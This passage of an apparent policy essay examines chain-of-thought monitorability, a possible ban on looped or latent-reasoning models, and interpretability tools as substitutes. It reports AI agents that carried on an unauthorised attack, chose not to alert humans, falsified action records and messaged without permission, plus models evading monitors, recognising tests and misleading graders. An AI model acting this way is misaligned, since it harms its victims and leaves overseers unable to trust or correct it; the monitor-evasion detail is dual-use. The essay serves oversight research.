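The reasoning also makes an innocent misunderstanding unlikely. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and carried on anyway. One noted that its task was impossible and its peers were taking part, and concluded, "We should continue." Wijk and colleagues searched the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did. They could not have counted these agents from actions alone, because an agent that considers reporting an attack and decides against it acts just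 like one that never thinks of it.

The agents also left more than 70,000 messages and files, which investigators could have read without any chains of thought. Much of what we know about how the agents divided up the work comes from those messages. Alex Mallen doubted that the investigators could have uncovered half as much without the reasoning. That is a guess, but the messages wouldn't show what an agent considered and never mentioned to the others. The reasoning was also a useful check on the other evidence, because the agents had falsified some records of actions in about 7% of the transcripts.

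Someone still has to read all this text, and many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Wijk and colleagues delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. About 5% of the agents in the attack had also run on Sol. The reading agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were studying. The investigators also couldn't rule out that these reading agents lied. Even when reasoning is legible, investigators can easily overlook something they haven't thought to ask about. An early search for deception missed the falsified records altogether.

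OpenAI used the same kind of evidence to trace the behavior back into training. Its monitors showed that agents became more likely to probe their surroundings and communicate without permission during a training run that contributed to the main attacking model. The company says its current monitoring system would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be optimistic, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the attack to improve its monitors. An earlier alert also might not have led to action. People at the company had noticed unauthorized messages in late May, but the leaders who handled the security incident in July didn't understand their significance.

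Testers can also learn from a model's reasoning when to distrust a good result. OpenAI's system card for Astra includes tests by Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI models. In one test, Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in about half of Apollo's samples at the highest reasoning effort, Astra wrote in its chain of thought that it might be under evaluation. Apollo therefore declined to treat the low rates of misconduct as substantial evidence that the model was well aligned. Without the chain of thought, Apollo would have had much less reason to doubt that evidence.

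### What the text can leave out

Developers can spoil this evidence by penalizing particular content in the chain of thought. Davies and Bearman warn that such penalties push a model to hide its bad intentions instead of changing its behavior. They cite a March 2025 study by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI on reward hacking, in which a model earns a good grade without doing its task as intended.

A model may also omit what drove its answer even when nobody has penalized its reasoning. Testers can find such cases by changing one detail of a prompt and running both versions many times. Suppose a model recommends surgery in 40 of 100 runs, but in 60 of 100 when the prompt adds that the patient wants it. The patient's opinion probably changed about 20 answers. If the model gives only medical reasons every time, those reasons may look sound in each run, but they can't fully explain the difference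 between the two sets. Nobody can tell from the text which answers the opinion changed.

OpenAI found this pattern in Astra in two tests, one that added a patient's opinion to a health question and one about destructive actions. Astra gave reasons that seemed independent of the change that had influenced it, and longer reasoning didn't fix the problem. In the health test, though, Astra's final answers acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did, so some of the evidence missing from the chain of thought was available to anyone who read the answer.

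Despite these omissions, an investigator can still learn a great deal from a chain of thought that reveals misbehavior, but a harmless-looking one is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

### How much harder Astra is to monitor

OpenAI ran Guan and colleagues' test suite on Astra, using a second AI model as the monitor. Some tests change the prompt, as in the surgery example. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a math problem that requires a particular theorem, and the monitor has to identify which steps Astra took. In the rest, the monitor has to predict something about the result, such as whether Astra cheated on a coding task. OpenAI compared three versions of the monitor.

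| Monitor | What it reads besides the task | Result for Astra compared with Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | The chain of thought | Worse at most lengths of reasoning, though the gap narrows as the reasoning gets longer |
| Actions only | Answers, commands and their results | Better |
| Full context | The chain of thought, commands and their results | Worse at most lengths |

Most of the decline comes from Astra writing less than Sol at the same setting, and more often writing almost nothing. At longer lengths, its reasoning is nearly as informative as Sol's in most tests. This suggests developers could recover much of the loss by getting Astra to write more. In one test, however, Astra seemed unable to make itself easier to monitor when testers asked it to.

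The improvement for monitors that see only actions is less encouraging than it looks, because OpenAI attributes some of it to flaws in the tests and, in one case, to Astra being worse at concealment than Sol. Monitors that could read the chain of thought still did substantially better overall than those that saw only actions.

OpenAI also instructed Astra to misbehave without getting caught. Astra sometimes evaded monitors that read only its reasoning, but monitors that saw the full context caught nearly all of the sabotage. In one test, merely telling Astra about a monitor made its reasoning less revealing.

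So for many kinds of severe damage, a company that lost the chain of thought could still rely on watching what its models do. It would struggle much more to detect misconduct that looks like an honest mistake, such as a model deliberately doing poor safety research. The chain of thought is most valuable in those cases, yet OpenAI already doubts that it could reliably catch Astra underperforming on purpose. Some of the monitoring ability that a ban is supposed to protect may therefore already be gone.

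OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) similarly concludes that developers need ways to audit a model's alignment beyond reading its chain of thought. But it also emphasizes that most of the worrying results come from tests where OpenAI told Astra to hide something. Those tests measure Astra's ability to hide things and don't show that it often does so unprompted.

### Controlling the reasoning and doing without it

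Two further measurements help explain the decline. One is controllability, which is how well a model can shape its reasoning on request. OpenAI's test has more than 13,000 tasks, each combining an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to write it only in lowercase letters. Following such instructions is harmless, but a model that can do it might also be able to keep something incriminating out of its reasoning. Longer reasoning is harder to control, so the fairest comparison is between reasoning of similar length.

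The other measurement is how much a model can do without written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute gave models competition math problems and made them answer immediately. It then estimated each model's time horizon, which here means how long a person would take to solve problems that the model gets right half the time.

| Measurement | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
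| Controllability, chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Controllability (UK AI Security Institute) | not given | 48% | 93% |
| Time horizon without written reasoning (UK AI Security Institute) | not given | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

The two controllability tests are different, so we can't compare 61% with 93%. But both found a large increase from Sol to Astra.

Astra's time horizon is about 8.6 times Sol's (30.9 / 3.6). The institute warns that Astra's figure may be too high because some of the problems or their answers may have been in its training data, so it could have remembered answers instead of working them out. Even if Astra's true horizon were half as long, it would still be more than four times Sol's. OpenAI also found in its own tests that Astra could do many more tasks without written reasoning, including tasks that required an immediate numerical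 answer. Outsiders can't easily check this, because OpenAI has no plans to offer the public a version with reasoning switched off.

The institute found that Astra's reasoning is generally understandable but more compressed than that of earlier models, with more unclear phrases. Some of these phrases would probably make sense to a reader with more context. The institute had little time and didn't test whether Astra could evade a monitor, so its results cover only abilities that could help with evasion.

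Most attempts to read a model's reasoning would fail if the model could hide it inside unrelated text. To test for this ability, OpenAI gave Astra a coding job and told it to secretly solve a math problem that required at least 1,000 tokens of reasoning. A full-context monitor caught it every time. OpenAI concludes that Astra probably can't conceal complex reasoning of this kind, so the danger may be largely limited to misconduct that requires no written reasoning.

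That conclusion is a little too reassuring. The monitor was looking specifically for irrelevant math, but a real monitor may not have such a clear target. A model's written reasoning can also help it do a harmful task without revealing the task's purpose. But the test suggests that Astra still has to do its hardest reasoning in text that someone can read, and advocates of a ban want to keep it that way.

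### Models from other companies

In some tests, the later GPT-6.2 Astra was better than the original at evading monitors that read its reasoning, so OpenAI hasn't clearly reversed the trend. Gemini 4 Argon is also harder to monitor than its predecessors, though Davies and Bearman quote Google DeepMind as judging its reasoning "free of spontaneous obfuscation." They also report that Anthropic has raised concerns about how well its models can be monitored, especially its most powerful ones, the Mythos class.

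Claude models controlled their reasoning better than OpenAI's models until Astra caught up. Mythos models usually have more control than Anthropic's smaller Opus models, which suggests that control increases with capability. But under the standard instructions in one test, Mythos Preview had more control than the later Mythos 5.1, so newer models don't always seem to be harder to monitor in this respect.

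These reports make it less likely that the decline has a single cause specific to OpenAI. They don't show how large the decline is across the industry, because the companies use different tests.

### Why monitorability is falling

Developers can't weigh monitorability in their decisions, as Korbak and colleagues recommended, without knowing which decisions affect it. Researchers have at least five explanations for the decline in Astra's monitorability. Those explanations have to account for both Astra's ability to do more without writing out its reasoning and its greater control over what it writes.

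OpenAI favors the explanation that Astra is more intelligent, which would also make it better at following instructions about its reasoning. Korbak, who is investigating the cause at OpenAI, reports that models' control over their reasoning has been strongly correlated with their ability to do without it across a few generations. But OpenAI changed many things between generations, and with so few models, anything that increased each time would show a similar correlation. If OpenAI is right, a ban on recurrence would do little to stop the decline.

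Reinforcement learning could also account for both changes. OpenAI saw Astra's control over its reasoning increase during this stage of training. The reassuring result from Guan and colleagues was only an average, and on some tasks that models could do with less reasoning, the chains got shorter during training and monitorability fell. More tasks will be like this as models improve. Developers might be able to fix the problem by changing how they train, but a ban on designs wouldn't address it. OpenAI is studying whether it can reverse the increase in control in future training runs.

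Developers can also train on the reasoning by accident. If a grader meant to see only a model's answer also sees its chain of thought, the model could learn to write reasoning that the grader rewards. OpenAI made this mistake with earlier models, investigated, and concluded that the effects were unlikely to be substantial. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* found the evidence good enough to remove about 80% of the additional concern that the mistake would otherwise have caused. Anthropic has also accidentally exposed the reasoning of some Claude models to this kind of pressure, which might explain why those models had so much control over their reasoning.

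OpenAI is fairly confident that it didn't put significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning. Accidental grading of that reasoning also doesn't easily explain why Astra got so much better at doing math without writing out its reasoning. If accidental grading did contribute, the remedy should be a rule requiring companies to check what their graders have access to, rather than a ban on designs. Such a rule would address the cause and be less burdensome.

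Astra may have learned about monitoring from its training data. People have published a great deal about how AI companies read their models' reasoning, and newer models train on more of it. This could explain why Astra revealed less when testers told it about a monitor, but it doesn't explain the improvement in math, and there is little direct evidence for this explanation. If this is the cause, filtering the data might help, but banning an architecture wouldn't.

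### How much recurrent depth could explain

The remaining explanation, recurrent depth, is the only one of the five that a ban on designs would directly address. Its possible contribution can be roughly estimated. If looping had doubled Astra's depth compared with Sol's, the upper-end factor from experiments on open models, about 6.2, would raise the time horizon from 3.6 minutes to about 22. Other improvements would then only have to multiply it by 1.4 to reach 30.9 minutes.

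The true factor is probably lower. If looping multiplied the horizon by only 2.5, the horizon would rise to 9 minutes, and other causes would have to account for a further factor of 3.4. We don't know the depth of either model, so we can't tell whether looping accounts for most of the increase or very little of it.

Recurrence is less convincing as an explanation for Astra's control over its reasoning. Controllability rose from 1.7% in GPT-5.5 to 16.1% in Sol. That is about an 11-fold increase in the odds of success (successes divided by failures), compared with about 8-fold from Sol to Astra. The reports about recurrence concerned only Astra, so unless Sol also used it, something else was already making OpenAI's models better at controlling what they wrote.

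OpenAI says it is quite confident that architectural changes didn't cause the difference in controllability. That statement doesn't cover the time horizon, where looping should have its clearest effect. Korbak's claim that intelligence explains the whole decline does cover the time horizon, but outsiders can't check it.

The evidence so far suggests several causes, and general capability and reinforcement learning are likely important ones. A ban on recurrence probably wouldn't restore the monitorability that Astra has lost, but it could prevent the much larger loss that full recurrence might cause.

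### An experiment that could separate the causes

A company could learn a lot by training ordinary and looped models to the same perplexity and measuring both before and after reinforcement learning. Matching them on perplexity would roughly remove general capability as an explanation for any difference. With invented figures, their time horizons without written reasoning might look like this:

| Design | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
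|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Looped | 8 minutes | 24 minutes |

In this example, the looped model makes most of its gain during reinforcement learning, but the same training helps the ordinary model much less. Banning loops would therefore reduce the final figure from 24 minutes to 6. Someone who had studied only the looped model might miss this and attribute the gain to training alone. Likewise, OpenAI's finding that Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning doesn't rule out that the architecture contributed. If the final figures were instead 22 minutes for the ordinary model and 24 for the looped one, a ban would accomplish almost nothing.

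The company should measure controllability on the same models, since the causes may differ. It could test the effect of training data by removing documents about monitoring from half of the initial training runs. Four runs would cover every combination of looping and filtering. The company could then copy each model before reinforcement learning and deliberately grade the reasoning of one copy, to find out how much damage accidental grading might do.

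OpenAI could first run Astra with fewer loops and repeat the tests, which would cost less. The results would be hard to interpret if the model stopped working, as Huginn did on math problems when it ran only one loop. Brief further training might let Astra adjust to fewer loops.

Using small models would make all of this affordable. If looping made even small models much harder to monitor, that would be a good reason to restrict it in large ones. If it didn't, companies would still need to repeat the comparison at a larger scale, because Astra's control over its reasoning may depend on abilities that small models don't have.

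## Whether tools that read internal activity can take its place

Many people hope that interpretability tools will reveal what models leave out if they keep writing down less of their reasoning. How long a restriction like the Frontier Model Forum's norm would last also depends on how good these tools are, since the norm applies only until they provide insight similar to that from written reasoning.

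Tools that read internal activity played no visible part in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Henry (2026) reports in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the words "activation," "interpretability" and "mechanistic" appear nowhere in METR's 91-page report or OpenAI's 51 pages. METR's investigators couldn't query the main attacking model, and OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either.

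Henry concludes that the model looked unreadable because nobody had read it. This slightly overrates the tools, since the attack involved a large model, a complex environment and long chains of thought. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Henry also quotes, wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with all of these.

The tools read activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it runs. A developer can easily record these numbers, but working out what they mean is hard.

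### Probes

A probe tests for one concept that a researcher has chosen in advance. Suppose a model's vectors had only three numbers. The researcher records the vectors while the model processes text about cats and averages them to get (0.8, 0, 0.35). For other text, the average is (0.2, 0, 0.05). Subtracting the second average from the first gives (0.6, 0, 0.3), a direction that represents "cat."

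To score a new vector, the researcher multiplies it by this direction, number by number, and adds the results. The vector (0.7, 0.1, 0.4) scores 0.42 + 0 + 0.12 = 0.54, while (0.1, 0.5, 0.1) scores 0.09. With a threshold of 0.3, the probe would detect a cat only in the first.

Simple differences in internal activity have been useful, even though *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a newcomer's guide, calls taking them "the dumbest possible technique." In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda lists Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized tests among the projects that influenced his view of the field.

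Anthropic later used the same idea on Claude Opus 4.6. Researchers subtracted the model's activations on an ordinary prompt from its activations on a matching prompt that said the model was being tested. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that a separate tool found more signs that the model recognized a test when they added the resulting direction to its activity during six evaluations, and fewer when they subtracted it. So the direction seems to be related to recognizing tests.

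False alarms are a bigger problem for a probe than for a monitor that reads text, because staff can often dismiss a false alarm quickly by reading the model's reasons in its chain of thought, whereas a probe gives them only a score. Suppose a probe for deception catches 95% of deceptive actions and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If 100 of a model's next million actions are deceptive, the probe will catch 95 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 will be real. Probes also can't find kinds of misconduct that nobody has built a probe for.

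### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network meant to find the concepts without people specifying them first. It learns a long list of directions, called features, and rebuilds each vector by adding multiples of only a few of them. In our three-number model, the features might be (1, 1, 0) for "cat" and (1, 0, 1) for "chair." The autoencoder would split the vector (1.4, 0.9, 0.5) into 0.9 of "cat" and 0.5 of "chair."

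A network's features come without labels, so a person or another model has to look at the passages that activate each feature most strongly and guess what they have in common. The guess can be badly wrong. According to *God Help Us*, a feature that researchers had labeled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text unrelated to religion. Different teams studying the same model also found different features.

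Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders could help AI auditors discover a model's hidden motive. Anthropic had trained the model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, to do whatever it believed would score well with the system that graded its answers, and to conceal this. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help the auditors in any version of the test. They revealed particular habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the motive behind them.

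In earlier work, auditors succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the documents that gave the model its motive, and failed with one trained on other text. A developer investigating a real problem usually won't know which documents caused it.

Sparse autoencoders did better on a narrower question. Testers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The features identified by the autoencoders suggested that it had worked out the last two digits before using the calculator and had relied on them more than on the calculator's result. This is a useful explanation of one odd answer, but finding it took a separate investigation.

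In October the interpretability company Goodfire argued more optimistically that researchers may not need sparse autoencoders, because a model's own neurons are already legible. *I Can See Everything* quotes Goodfire's estimate that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open model, have one main job, if we count a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. The estimate comes from preliminary audits. Some people at OpenAI called the work historic, while a number of interpretability researchers thought it was merely fine. Even if researchers knew the job of every neuron, an overseer would still have to work out what millions of neurons were doing together over a long task.

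### Translating activity into sentences

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built a tool that describes a vector in ordinary English. It uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy receives a vector, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way up, and writes a short description. The second copy receives only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Reinforcement learning rewards the first copy for descriptions that help the second rebuild the vector accurately.

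The team measures success by the share of variation that survives the round trip:

1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt vector) / (average squared error from always guessing the mean vector).

If the rebuilt vectors have an average squared error of 0.3 and guessing the mean would give an error of 1, the score is 0.7. The team's translators scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so their descriptions lost a fair amount of information.

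This score doesn't require good English, so the team kept the descriptions readable by first training both copies on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 imagined what a language model would be thinking about. Dubach (2026) points out in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that the translator's "internal monologue" voice comes partly from this training. We therefore shouldn't treat its phrasing as the model's own words.

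The results are still impressive. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the tool's descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the team to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. In an audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the tool also found signs that the model was trying to mislead a grader, which its written output never mentioned.

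The tool also helped auditors of the model with the hidden motive find that motive without access to the training data. Dubach puts their success rate at 12% to 15%, four or five times that of the baselines. That is still too low for the tool to replace a chain of thought that states the motive.

The most careful experiment tested whether Opus 4.6 recognized evaluations without saying so. The team translated 50 randomly chosen vectors from each transcript, and a grader flagged the transcript if any description referred to a test. On seven evaluations in which the model never wrote that it suspected a test, the grader flagged more than 5% of transcripts. Dubach reports 26% for one coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% for ordinary conversations with Claude.

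To measure false alarms, the team ran the tool on 50 real coding sessions. It flagged two (4%), both of them conversations about designing evaluations. With so few sessions, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 14%. Translating more of each transcript would catch more real cases but also raise more false alarms. If errors were independent, a 4% false alarm rate from translating 50 vectors per transcript would rise to 98% with 5,000. Errors probably cluster in a few confusing transcripts, so the actual increase would be smaller.

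The tool is also hard to use on long transcripts because it writes about 500 tokens to describe a single vector. Some transcripts from the Hugging Face attack ran to millions of tokens, and translating one vector per token could take 500 million tokens for every million in the transcript. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the method impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens, so auditors have to choose which passages to translate.

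### Anthropic changes its priorities

Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its original goal of fully understanding how neural networks work, which had proved difficult. The team now focuses on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey considers translating internal activity into text one promising approach, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production. But the team doesn't think they are reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Improving them is urgent because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

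Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes it as a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems and measuring progress on them. A law that allowed opaque designs only once researchers fully understood them could therefore block them indefinitely, since two of the leading teams no longer have full understanding as their main goal. A law that required equally good monitoring would be more realistic.

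### Reading models that reason in vectors

Most of this work concerns ordinary models, but models that have replaced their written steps with vectors are more relevant to a ban. Researchers can often follow the reasoning of these models on easy problems.

In *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues studied a 1-billion-parameter model that does arithmetic in six vectors. In one problem, a team has 3 members and recruits 5 more, and then each member recruits 2 people. The solution is 3 + 5 = 8, then 8 × 2 = 16, then 8 + 16 = 24. The researchers applied the step that normally turns a vector into a word and looked at the top-ranked words. The third vector gave "8" and the fifth gave "16."

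They then checked whether the model was using these numbers by replacing its vectors with averages from other problems. The model's accuracy didn't change when those problems had the same intermediate values, but it fell when the values were different. Changing only the fifth vector sometimes produced the answer that the new value implied. For example, changing the vector's value from 16 to 20 would imply an answer of 8 + 20 = 28.

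This is good evidence that the researchers had found real steps, but every problem came from one of 20 templates with exactly two intermediate values. The vectors also helped the model only slightly on a standard set of school math problems, where it scored 41.6% with them and 36.7% when it answered immediately.

*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) is a broader study of four small models that used Coconut or a related method. On logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answers without using their vectors, which left nothing to interpret. On school arithmetic, the vectors mattered, so the researchers searched them for the steps of a correct solution.

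| What the researchers searched for | How often they found it |
|---|---|
| A correct solution, when the model's answer was right | 65–93% |
| A correct solution, when the model's answer was wrong | 24–36% |
| The best match among five solutions to other problems | 2–8% |

The low figures for unrelated solutions show that the researchers weren't just finding whatever they looked for. But the search could take numbers from the question as well as from the vectors. Using the vectors alone, it found a correct solution for only 8% to 17% of right answers in three of the four models. The vectors in those models mostly held results, such as 8, rather than the numbers that produced them.

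*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* also found compressed versions of reasoning steps in such vectors. The early vectors influenced what followed the most. Adjusting the vectors made the models more accurate, so the researchers had evidently learned something about how the vectors worked.

These results may depend on how the models learned to reason. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's models trained on written solutions, and the model that Cywinski and colleagues studied learned to reason in words and vectors at the same time. Both teams warn that a model without training in written reasoning might be much harder to read. A frontier company that wanted the full benefit of reasoning in vectors would have good reason to use reinforcement learning to find better ways of doing it.

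Researchers know less about looped transformers. *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (2026) calls it an open challenge to understand how a model's vectors change from one loop to the next. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), testingthewaters expects at least some of Goodfire's work to carry over to the companies' private models, but perhaps not if full recurrence becomes normal.

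*latent reasoning models might be a good thing* argues that if one vector holds a whole thought, an overseer may find it easier to read than a long chain of thought that is becoming less faithful anyway. This is possible, but a vector can also hold too much to translate conveniently. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) cites a proof that certain route-finding problems need a number of vectors proportional to the size of the problem, but a number of written steps proportional to its square. Ignoring constants, a problem of size 100 would take 100 vectors or 10,000 written steps, so a full translation would need about 100 steps for each vector.

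The same paper describes training a decoder to turn each vector back into the written step it replaced. Developers could build such decoders into their designs, but a decoder that has learned what a good solution looks like might write one even when the model did something else.

### Checking a translation without an original

Researchers have to check translations of a model's internal vectors indirectly, because nobody can read the vectors the way a second French reader could read a French novel to check its translation.

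The round trip that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use is one such check, but false details can survive it. Their tool's description of a text about Korean historical records included a reference to a particular chronicle that wasn't in the text. Removing true claims from a description generally left the rebuilt vector less accurate than removing false ones did, but the difference was too unreliable to show whether any single claim was true. The team trusts general themes more than details, and trusts a claim more if it recurs across neighboring tokens. They could test these rules only on claims about the text the model was reading, and claims about what the model intends can't be checked against visible text.

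The two copies could also have developed a private code, rebuilding vectors from words that meant something else to us. When the team paraphrased the descriptions, reordered them or translated them into French, the scores fell only slightly, so there is little sign of a code so far.

A stronger check is to predict the effect of an intervention and then test it. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit," the team edited the description to mention a mouse and used the difference to alter the model's activity. The model changed its rhyme about half the time. Dilgren and Wiegreffe ran a similar test with arithmetic. If a vector seems to hold 3 + 5 = 8, changing the 5 in the question to a 6 should change the vector's result to 9. They made three such changes for each step. For their most legible model, they could verify a full solution in 93% of correct answers if at least one of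 the three changes had to work as predicted, but in only 67% if all three did. With a larger base model and the same training method, the figures fell by up to 49 percentage points.

These checks are easiest when we know what effect a change should have. We can predict how a sum changes when a 5 becomes a 6, but it is much harder to predict how a model's activity should change if the model slanted its safety research a little less.

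Mickens (2026) argues in *The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security* that no check can fully solve this problem, because translating between activations and language always loses something. He wants developers to rely on isolation that works regardless of the model's reasoning. This is sensible, but his objection also applies to the chain of thought, so it isn't a reason to prefer either method. An internal monitor can replace readable text if it is at least as good, even if it is imperfect.

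### Within a year?

In September, OpenAI's roon predicted that within a year some method of monitoring models' internal activity would be at least as good in every respect as reading their chain of thought. Ryan Greenblatt doubted that strong, working interpretability would arrive that soon. He added that internal monitors might still be better than reading the chain of thought, because the chain of thought could lose nearly all its value.

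Suppose that reading the chain of thought catches 80 of 100 serious violations today and an internal monitor catches 40. A year later, reading the chain of thought catches only 35 of 100, and the internal monitor catches 45. The internal monitor is now the better of the two, but it misses 55 violations, whereas the better method a year earlier missed 20. A rule that allowed opaque designs as soon as interpretability matched readable reasoning would therefore allow them even though monitoring had become less effective. The rule should instead compare new tools with a fixed standard, such as what monitors could learn from the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol.

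The evidence since September favors Greenblatt on timing. Goodfire's results and Anthropic's production monitors are real progress, but Anthropic's team won't yet rely on such monitors as its main defense. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), published on December 2, researchers still poorly understand how well many monitoring techniques work and where they fail. But three months is a short time in this field, and roon's deadline is nine months away.

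Greenblatt also finds it unsettling to depend on AI systems to decode other AI systems' activations. The best translator is a copy of the model it describes, so the two might share blind spots. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues hope the translator will report honestly even when the original model wouldn't, because its training rewards a complete description. They can't be sure of this, and they acknowledge that a model may hold information it can't put into words.

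### A test of equivalent insight

A fair comparison has to use a model that reasons without text. An ordinary model's activations contain traces of the words it has just read, including its own chain of thought. A translator could do well by repeating those words, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that theirs sometimes quoted the text directly. Such a translator might fail on a model that never wrote its reasoning down.

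Without written reasoning to compare against, the testers need another way to know the right answer. They could give a model a hidden motive themselves, as Anthropic did. Suppose an outside group prepares 40 pairs of models, each with one model that reasons in text and one that reasons in vectors. It gives both models in 20 of the pairs the same hidden motive and leaves the other 20 pairs unchanged. One team of auditors reads the chains of thought and another uses only tools that read internal activity, with the same time and budget.

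| Auditors | Hidden motives found (of 20) | Innocent models accused (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the chain of thought | 15 | 1 |
| Using internal tools | 14 | 8 |

In these invented results, the internal tools find almost as many motives as reading the model's reasoning does, but nobody could act on the motives they flag with much confidence, so the tools wouldn't provide equivalent insight.

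The auditors should also face questions they haven't prepared for. Testers could use opaque agents to stage an incident like the Hugging Face attack, in which the agents' actions alone gave a misleading picture of their motives, and ask the auditors to explain it. The transcripts would have to be long, because a tool that can translate only 10,000 tokens might never reach the important passage.

Finally, the testers should repeat the comparison after the company has used its internal monitors for a while. If the company trains its models to avoid setting off those monitors, the models may learn to hide things from them.

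OpenAI has begun to give access to people who could do this work. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that on November 16 the company signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Goodfire, whose researchers will examine the internals of OpenAI's models. Their main task is to monitor and debug training runs, so OpenAI would have to agree to add a comparison like this one.

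## Where a legal line could be drawn and whether rivals would keep to it

Until internal tools can pass a test like that, a law to protect readable reasoning has to restrict the models themselves, by limiting how much reasoning a model can do before it must write something down. A complete ban on concealed reasoning would outlaw every language model, including the ones its supporters want to keep, because every model does some concealed reasoning even to choose the next word of its chain of thought.

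### Counting the steps

Six months before the dispute over Astra, researchers at Google DeepMind had proposed a way to measure this. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without an interpretable intermediate step, such as a written word. Only steps that depend on earlier ones add to the length, so a billion multiplications done at the same time count as one step.

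The simplest version of the measure counts layers, including repeated ones. The first example in the table comes from the blog Astral Codex Ten.

| Design | Calculation | Layers before readable text |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, the middle two run three times | 1 + 2 × 3 + 1 | 8 |
| 120 layers, 60 of them run twice | 60 + 60 × 2 | 180 |
| 120 layers, vectors passed through 10,000 steps without text | 120 × 10,000 | 1,200,000 |

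A law couldn't rely on this count because engineers have no agreed definition of a layer. A company could halve its model's official depth by counting every two layers as one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem by breaking the model into a circuit of elementary operations, most of which combine two numbers. Adding eight numbers then takes three steps, with four additions in the first, two in the second and one in the third. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up.

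The depth of a model's function f is then

Depth(f) = the minimum, over all circuits C that compute f, of the longest path through C.

The circuits can't be unreasonably large compared with the model, because otherwise a table listing the answer to every possible input would make any model look shallow. The opaque serial depth is the greatest depth from one readable point in the computation to the next.

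For example, take a tiny network that receives one number and has two layers of four units each. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function, which takes two steps. Each unit in the second layer multiplies (one step), adds four numbers (two steps) and applies the function (one step), which takes four steps. The output multiplies and adds four numbers, which takes three steps. The depth is therefore at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

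Nobody can find the shortest circuit for a large model, but any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper bound on the depth. A company could therefore prove that it complies with a legal cap by producing a single circuit below the cap. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated by hand that Google's open model Gemma 3 has a depth of at most 4,490 steps in its 1-billion-parameter version and 11,662 in its 27-billion-parameter version. They also published software that calculates an upper bound from a model's code in seconds, though its results are about 28% higher than those calculated by hand.

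### What counts as readable

Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the user decide which points count as readable, and the result depends heavily on that choice. They suggest judging each point either by how well people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from that point alone or by what training optimized it for. Redwood Research turned the second idea into a rule that companies can apply before training a model.

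Under Redwood's rule, a model's output counts as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating text or other media that people understand. The developer can't add new kinds of output, such as vectors or invented symbols, or rebuild the model to treat words as a code for something else. The developer also can't train the model by sending error signals back through the words as if they were adjustable numbers. A model that merely translates its vectors into text and back would fail the rule.

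For an ordinary transformer, Redwood gives the approximation

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d is the number of entries in each vector, S is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose the 120-layer model has vectors of 16,384 numbers (2¹⁴) and reads about a million tokens (2²⁰). Each layer contributes 4 × 14 + 20 + 17 = 93 steps, so the depth is 120 × 93 = 11,160. Running half the layers twice raises it to 180 × 93 = 16,740. Passing vectors through 10,000 steps without text raises it to about 112 million.

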